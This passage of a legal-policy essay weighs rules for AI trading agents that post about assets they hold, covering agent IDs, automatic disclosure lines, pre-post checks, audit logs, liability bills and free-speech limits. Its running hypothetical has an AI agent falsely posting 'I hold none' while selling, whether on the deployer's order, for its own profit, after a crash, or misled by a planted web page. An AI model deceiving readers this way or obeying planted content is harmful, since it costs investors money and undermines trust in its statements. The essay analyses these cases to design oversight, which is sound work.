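| Registered identity | None directly | Helps find whoever is responsible in all four cases | Borrow somebody else's registration |
| Position line taken from the account | Lost record, lie for profit, planted web page | Contradicts an ordered lie, if the shares are in that account | Hold the asset in a second account or wallet |
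| Check before posting | The same three, if the claim is about holdings | Shows whether someone switched the check off | Keep payments and plans out of the records |
| Records of prompts, holdings and posts | None directly | Help show which of the four happened | Delete or edit the records |
| Duty to correct | Repeats, but not the first post | Punishes a company that knew and did nothing | Avoid finding out |

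### Linking the post to a person

X already requires automated accounts to name their operator, but it can drop that rule at any time, and the name doesn't link the account to any trades. A registry could link the posting account, the agent and the person responsible for both. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests identifiers that tie each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

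In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose a separate ID for each instance, roughly one chat session or one running copy with its own history. The ID would include or link to information such as the deployer's name and earlier incidents. Identifying the model isn't enough, because thousands of customers may run the same one with different instructions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that agents from the same release can share a version tag and a hash of the model's weights (a kind of digital fingerprint), so these narrow the possibilities but don't identify a single agent.

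Ordinary login credentials don't solve the problem either. The brokerage and X give the agent separate access tokens, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that such tokens can't link an agent's activity across services. The brokerage sees a sale of 40,000 shares and X sees a denial, but neither can tell that both came from the same agent. With a shared ID, a regulator could match the sale to the denial in minutes.

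IDs can be forged or stolen. Digital signatures make it hard to invent an ID in someone else's name, but a person can still lend a genuine one. Chan and colleagues think that users may hesitate to do this, because the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. But a promoter could pay a stranger to register the agent. A court would then look for the stranger, who might be held liable. People who run a model on their own computer also have no outside company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, and would still let agents without them use services.

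In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law should require AI agents to identify themselves. One of their reasons is that markets reward agents for doing so only when people can choose whom they deal with, and strangers often can't. This reason applies well to someone reading an X post. Agents that take economically significant actions would have to present credentials from a public registry, and businesses and platforms would have to verify them. Businesses and platforms that failed to do so might share the liability. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields, including finance.

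The main drawback of requiring agents to have identifiable owners is the loss of privacy, and Arbel and colleagues have a fairly good answer to it. A shop can check that a credit card is valid while the bank keeps the cardholder's identity private unless legally compelled to disclose it. In the same way, X could confirm that an agent had an identifiable owner without learning who the owner was.

Registration could also decide who is liable. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility of registering each agent that makes contracts or transactions to a person who is accountable for everything it does. That goes further than agency law, which limits liability by, for example, the scope of the agent's job. Blycha and colleagues describe a milder scheme by Werbach, in which basic registration only assigns an identifier. Standard registration also records the agent's function, responsible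 deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and offers deployers legal protections to encourage them to sign up. If those protections included a cap on liability, readers misled by an agent's statement would bear any losses above the cap.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a registry of trusted consumer agents at the FTC, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Registered agents would get secure access to large platforms and would have to act in their users' best interests. That duty would protect users rather than the people an agent might deceive, since an agent that lies to strangers so that its user can sell at $6.50 is arguably acting in that user's best interests.

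A registry would add little in the case of the small company, whose name is already on the profile. It would matter most for anonymous crypto agents, but it would also be hardest to enforce against them. Xu (2026) explains in *The Agent Economy* that anyone can create an identity on a blockchain by generating a pair of cryptographic keys, without anyone's approval. But an agent needs an account on a platform to reach an audience, and its deployer usually needs an exchange to get dollars. A regulator can order the companies that run platforms and exchanges to check credentials.

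### A position line that the model doesn't write

A more direct rule would require ordinary software, rather than the model, to write the disclosure. Just before each post about an asset, the software would look up the account's holdings and open orders at the brokerage and add a line such as "The operator holds 40,000 shares and has an order to sell at $6.50." The model could still praise the asset but couldn't edit that line. A crash, a planted web page or the pursuit of profit could still lead the agent to write "I hold none", but the added line would contradict it.

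A sell order matters more to readers than the shares do. An automatic disclosure line would have shown the sell order that Andrew Left placed just before his post about XL Fleet. But the small company's plan to sell might exist only in its agent's instructions, so the brokerage would have no order to report. The line would also miss a promoter's fee, because banks don't label payments as promotion fees. Someone at the company would have to enter both the plan and the fee.

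Disclosure also hurts honest traders. If everyone can see an order to sell at $6.50, others will try to sell at $6.49 first. A rule could reduce this harm by allowing traders to disclose ranges ("more than $100,000") and give a general warning that they may sell within a day. The company could also avoid the rule by posting nothing about the stock. EU law already requires much of this disclosure, so in the EU the rule would mainly change who writes the disclosure.

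On a public blockchain, readers could check a wallet's holdings without a broker's help. The deployer would sign a message with the wallet's private key to prove control of the wallet. Anyone could then look up the wallet's address in the public record and see what it held when the agent posted. For example, Lobstar Wilde's 52 million tokens were still visible there after the agent lost track of them.

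A deployer can defeat this check with a second wallet. The deployer buys a million tokens through an exchange, withdraws them to wallet B, and has the agent post from an account linked to wallet A, which is empty. Anyone could trace a transfer from A to B, but when the tokens come from an exchange, often only the exchange knows who owns B. A blockchain can prove that a person controls certain tokens, but not that they control no others. Xu proposes secure hardware that certifies which code an agent ran. That could show that nobody had tampered with the disclosure software, but the software would still report only the wallets it was set up to check.

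The best remedy is probably to require deployers to list every account and wallet they control and sign a statement that the list is complete. A deployer who knowingly left out the second wallet would then have lied personally, which is ordinary fraud. The trick of using a second wallet would still work, but there would now be a person with the intent that fraud requires.

### A check before posting

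In *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, a student note for an NYU law journal, Choudhuri suggests regular AI audits where AI interacts with the market, such as at trading firms and exchanges, to catch deceptive output before it spreads. The small company could apply this idea with a separate program that checks any claim about holdings, pay or plans in a draft post against company records, and blocks the post if the records contradict the claim.

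The statement "I hold none" is easy to check, but "I am not paid for this" can be checked only if somebody recorded the payment. Praise that omits the company's 40,000 shares contradicts nothing, so the program would also have to add a line disclosing the position whenever a draft discusses an asset the company owns.

Most of the program's warnings could be false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 drafts contain a false statement of interest, and that the program catches 95 of them but also stops 1% of the others. It would stop 1,094 drafts, of which 999 would be fine. Reviewing about 1% of drafts takes little work, but a person who finds that nine warnings in ten are wrong may start to approve everything.

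The part of the checker that recognises claims in ordinary language may itself be an AI model, with the same weaknesses as the model it checks. But comparing zero with 40,000 is arithmetic, and a planted web page cannot change the result if the program gets its data only from the brokerage.

It might be simpler to stop one agent from both trading an asset and talking about it. Arbel and colleagues' registry could publish limits on each agent, such as which assets it may trade, and these limits could include a ban on posting about those assets. A company could get around this by using two agents. A rule against selling for a day after a post would be harder to avoid, but either rule would also prevent some useful speech, since people who own a stock often know the most about it.

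### Records of what the agent saw and did

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, already requires algorithmic trading firms to keep detailed records and notify regulators of their activities, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026). *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent payments, argues that an audit trail for AI agents needs to include the model's reasoning as well as the transactions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says a trustworthy system must preserve audit evidence and a link from each agent to its principal.

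The useful record for a post is the model's full input when it wrote the post: the instructions, the stored notes, any web pages, and the holdings at that minute. If the instructions contain "say we don't own it", someone ordered the lie. If the notes are blank after a restart, the crash explains the false statement. A fake filing among the web pages suggests that an outsider misled the model. If the record shows none of these and the input included the holdings, the most likely explanation is that the model lied for profit, though a chance error is still possible.

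Storing the logs would be cheap because text takes up little space. The bigger drawback is that every log becomes potential evidence and may contain private information about the deployer's clients. The model's stated reasons may also be made up, but the record of what it read doesn't depend on whether those reasons are true.

A company with something to hide could edit the log afterwards. To make such edits detectable, a rule could require the software to publish a hash of the log with each post. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but the log will no longer match it if anyone changes a single character. If a company lost its log altogether, courts could presume that the log would have hurt its case.

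Records would still help the SEC more than a post's readers, who generally can't see them until a judge lets their lawsuit proceed. Congress could let a plaintiff obtain the log for one disputed post before that ruling. Companies would object that this invites people to sue over every bad trade and then search for a reason, which the 1995 Act tried to stop. Limiting the request to a single post, and to plaintiffs who can show that they traded after it, would answer most of that objection.

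### A duty to correct

No rule will catch every false statement when it is first made. Under a duty to correct, once the company learned that "I hold none" was false, it would have to say so promptly from the same account and could not trade the stock until it had. The correction would have mattered to anyone about to buy at $6.50.

Because the duty starts with knowledge, a company could avoid it by never reading its agent's posts. The rule would therefore have to require the company to compare the day's posts with the day's holdings regularly, say every evening. Skipping the comparison would itself be a violation.

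Corrections tend to reach fewer people than the original claim. A law or X's own rules could require it to show the correction to every account that saw the original post.

The duty works less well for "I am not selling", which can be out of date within a day. Before selling, the company would have to announce that it had changed its mind, which would push the price down. Most traders would therefore never promise not to sell, which seems a good result.

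### Negligence and a shifted burden of proof

If Congress or a state made deployers liable for carelessness, the reader would only have to show that a careful company would have checked the account. The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill from September 2025, would similarly make developers liable for failing to use reasonable care in design.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, sees two practical obstacles. First, AI has few accepted standards, so a court may not know what a careful company would have done. Second, most states reduce or bar a claim if the victim was also at fault. If a jury found a reader 20% at fault for trusting a bot on X, the reader would recover $1,600 of a $2,000 loss in most of the country, but nothing in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia or Washington, D.C., where any fault defeats the claim.

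Haykel suggests shifting the burden of proof to the developer once a plaintiff shows that an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry practice. The plaintiff would then not have to prove fault, and the developer would have to show that it had reasonable safeguards. Haykel thinks developers can often prevent harm at the lowest cost, while Cato takes the opposite view. The same shift would suit deployers too, because they, not the reader, hold the logs.

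He also considers no-fault compensation, in which a fund pays victims quickly and nobody has to prove blame. That may work when an agent spends somebody's money on the wrong thing. It looks unworkable for trading losses, because everyone who had lost money on a stock would have an incentive to claim they had read a post about it.

### The FAIRR Act

The boldest liability rule so far is Section 7 of the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, a 2023 U.S. Senate bill. Anyone who "directly or indirectly" deployed an AI model, or caused someone to deploy it, would be treated as having met any state-of-mind requirement in federal securities law for whatever the model did, unless they took reasonable steps to prevent the violation, such as writing and enforcing suitable policies.

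This would change the result for the small company in three of the four cases. Because it didn't check the account, it would be treated as having acted with scienter in the crash, the lie for profit and the planted web page, and the reader could sue under Rule 10b-5 for the whole $2,000. The fourth case, the ordered lie, is already fraud. Critics who saw the bill as a threat to developers presumably had the phrase "caused to be deployed" in mind. The bill also stopped developers from using contracts to escape liability for design defects that led to securities violations, which could undo the small company's $240 cap.

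Another section would have tripled the maximum penalty for violations involving "machine-manipulated media". Congress uses that term for altered or generated video, images and audio, so a text post would probably not qualify.

Choudhuri objects that people would be liable for conduct they couldn't have foreseen, which could discourage useful AI. The defence of reasonable steps answers much of this objection, because a deployer who had checked the account and still got an unforeseeable result would not be liable. The defence is less helpful to someone who accepted the default settings of a brokerage's ready-made agent and doesn't know what steps would be reasonable. A regulator could help by declaring certain settings sufficient for the defence.

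A more serious flaw in the drafting was that, read literally, a deployer could go to prison under the section for a post that nobody intended, because the wilfulness that securities crimes require is a state of mind. Adding a sentence to limit the section to civil cases would have fixed this.

Warner and Senator John Kennedy reintroduced the lapsed bill on August 6, 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, 2026). According to *FAIRR Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, the new version relies more on regulation and would give the SEC 180 days to write rules on testing, monitoring, human oversight and what AI systems have permission to do. PRIA lists issuers, brokers, dealers and self-regulatory organisations as the firms covered, and mentions no automatic finding of scienter. That list excludes a person running an agent from home, and it includes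 the small company only if "issuer" means any firm that has issued shares.

### A sliding scale

Choudhuri would instead vary the standard with the risk. The standard would depend on the AI's purpose, design and autonomy, how predictable the harm was, how closely humans supervised the AI, and how much they could see of its decisions. The strictest standard would make companies, underwriters and experts liable regardless of fault if they used autonomous AI for a registration statement without meaningful safeguards. A plaintiff would still have to prove scienter under the most lenient standard, which would apply where AI helped to draft routine disclosures from verified past data under close supervision.

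The small company's agent falls between the two. It acted without supervision, which points towards strict liability, but it posted about a stock already trading in the market, the setting of Choudhuri's lenient example. Two judges could reasonably disagree, and the company wouldn't know which standard applied until it lost the case. Fixed categories would make the scale more predictable. For example, the strict category could automatically include any agent that both trades an asset and posts about it without review.

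The strict end of the scale would change the law less than it seems to, since Section 11 already makes the issuer liable for innocent errors in a registration statement. It would mainly remove the reasonable-care defence from underwriters and experts. Choudhuri addresses her proposal to the SEC, but the agency can't drop scienter from Rule 10b-5 unless Congress acts, because the Supreme Court held in *Hochfelder* that the statute requires scienter.

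### Whether enforcement is enough

Davis Polk reports that Joseph Hall also wants Congress to act, partly because securities law relies on categories, such as "adviser", that assume humans do the regulated work. Without legislation, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), the SEC may have to decide case by case which firms count as brokers when they give agents access to the market, and the results "could be litigated for years."

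Others think existing law is nearly sufficient. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said there is "no AI exemption" to the laws on the books. Peterson and Nolette, who quote her, doubt that those laws are adequate where a crime requires a guilty mind. Dean Ball gives a fuller defence of this view in Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*. He argues that nobody can design a legal framework for AI agents from scratch, because nobody can foresee the complications. He wants judges to adapt agency law gradually, starting from the idea that an AI model is a tool and its speech is the user's speech. He makes an exception for a model that "wildly violates" its instructions and the terms it runs under.

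Ball argues persuasively that foresight is limited, and a detailed statute from 2023 would already look dated. His approach would also make the small company responsible for the words "I hold none". But it wouldn't establish scienter, and judges can't gradually do away with a requirement that the Supreme Court has read into a statute. Enforcement alone works when someone orders an agent to lie, but it can't give a reader misled through carelessness a federal claim.

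Congress has shown more interest in hacking by AI agents than in their false statements. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents but doesn't cover false statements.

### How large a penalty would deter the lie

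A company that is thinking about ordering the lie will compare its $60,000 gain with what it expects to pay. If the chance of getting caught is one in five, a penalty deters only if

0.2 × penalty > $60,000

so the penalty has to exceed $300,000. That total can include the $60,000 the company must hand back. Disgorgement alone would be far too little, because the company would keep the money four times out of five and merely lose its gain the fifth time, for an average profit of $48,000.

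The one-in-five figure is an assumption. For an anonymous wallet, one in fifty may be closer, and the penalty would then have to exceed $3 million.

US law already lets the SEC seek more than $1 million per violation from a company for serious frauds, but collecting the money is harder. Suppose a company gains $60,000 from a lie and will then have only $100,000 in total. A one-in-five chance of losing everything costs it $20,000 on average, so the lie still earns it an average of $40,000, however large the penalty. To deter this company with financial penalties alone, the authorities would have to catch it more than 60% of the time.

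Registered identities and reliable records would raise the chance of catching those responsible for false statements, so they can partly replace larger penalties. Prison also deters people who couldn't pay a fine, but it can only be imposed on a human who acted wilfully.

The calculation is different for carelessness, where the company is deciding whether to pay for a check rather than whether to lie. Suppose a check on the agent's posts costs $500 a year. Without it, one agent in a thousand posts a falsehood each year, and such a post costs 300 readers $2,000 each. The check would save readers $600 a year on average, though the benefit to society is smaller because some of what they lose is other sellers' gain. But a company with $100,000 could lose no more than that, even if it were certain to be sued under a negligence rule. Its expected loss without the check is therefore at most $100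 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend $500 on the check.

### Bonds, insurance and liable intermediaries

The main argument for involving someone with more money is that a deployer may be unable to pay all that it should. The simplest way to involve them is to require a bond. Before its agent could both trade and post, the small company would have to get a bonding firm to guarantee the missing $200,000. Because the firm would have to pay if the company couldn't, and then try to recover the money, it would examine the company closely before giving the guarantee.

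A flat $200,000 bond would shut out nearly every ordinary customer. Tying the amount to the size of the position would be fairer. A customer who made the same 30% return as the small company on $1,000 of stock would gain $300. With the same one-in-five chance of being penalized, a penalty above $1,500 would deter that customer, who could probably pay it without a bond.

Compulsory insurance fits careless deployers better, as it does careless drivers. An insurer that had to cover the full $600,000 loss would expect to save $600 a year by insisting on the $500 check. Compulsory insurance would do little about a lie the deployer ordered, which insurance seldom covers. Insurers may also be unwilling to sell the policy. At a Senate hearing in July 2025, industry witnesses warned that insurers were pulling back coverage, according to PYMNTS's *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox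 for Financial Services*. Requiring insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban. Legislators could start with low limits on the required coverage and raise them as insurers gained experience.

A third approach is to make an intermediary liable. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a pending bill, the SCAM Act, that would bar online platforms from showing paid fraudulent advertisements unless they had taken reasonable steps to keep them out. A similar rule could cover brokerages that let agents trade, or platforms that carry the agents' posts. These companies have money, and they can impose checks on thousands of deployers at once.

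Intermediaries would object that each sees only half of the conduct, since the brokerage sees the trades and X sees the posts. A shared ID would remove much of that excuse. The greater danger is that intermediaries would ban agents, as some banks already plan to. Limiting their liability to cases in which they failed to verify an ID or require a check would give them a reason to keep serving agents.

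Arbel and colleagues would go further and create "A-corps", companies that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. Each A-corp would hold its own property, and Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in charge to obey the law to avoid losing it. But by the arithmetic above, an A-corp with $100,000 and a one-in-five chance of getting caught would still profit from the lie, so a law that created such companies should also set a minimum amount of capital.

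Xu proposes using an agent's reputation as collateral instead, so that misconduct leaves a permanent mark on the blockchain. But a deployer can generate new keys and start again with a clean record. The penalty works only if readers ignore agents without a history, which followers of new memecoins don't seem to do.

### The free-speech limits

The First Amendment protects commentary about stocks, so any US rule for agents' posts must be able to survive a First Amendment challenge. Punishing deliberate fraud raises little difficulty, but imposing liability without fault is riskier. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from doing so for defamation, partly because people who fear liability for an innocent mistake may say nothing. *Gertz* doesn't govern securities law, but a rule would be safer if it included a defence for those who took reasonable steps to avoid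 false statements.

A disclosure rule also compels speech, as Left's lawyers argued about trading plans. The Court has been lenient toward rules that make advertisers add facts that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", a standard it set in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A share count fits that description well. An agent's opinion of a stock isn't necessarily an advertisement, though, so a deployer could argue that the lenient standard doesn't apply. The reply is that this deployer is selling the stock its agent praises, so the post looks much more like an advertisement than a newspaper column does. A requirement to disclose future plans would be harder to defend than a requirement to disclose a number, because plans are uncertain.

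Licensing is the option most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In *Lowe*, the majority avoided the constitutional question, but three justices would have held that the government couldn't stop an unregistered publisher from offering impersonal advice. In 1999 a federal judge in Washington reached a similar result for publishers of commodity trading advice. A law that made every AI agent register before it could mention a stock would face the same objection. It would also threaten anonymous speech, which the Court protected in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). A safer law would impose duties only on agents that trade. Anybody could run an agent that talks about stocks, but an agent with a brokerage account would need an ID and would have to disclose its operator's position when it discussed anything the account held.

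An agent's posts may not get full protection. Ball quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked in the 2024 *NetChoice* cases about social media whether a human has made an expressive choice at all when a platform hands its moderation to an AI tool. If no human chose the words "I hold none", the small company may have a weaker claim that the post was its own speech. But a court might protect the post anyway, because readers have their own right to receive information.

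The company would have to be careful that its arguments don't conflict. It would want to claim the agent's words as its own to get free speech protection for the post, but disclaim them to avoid liability under *Janus*.
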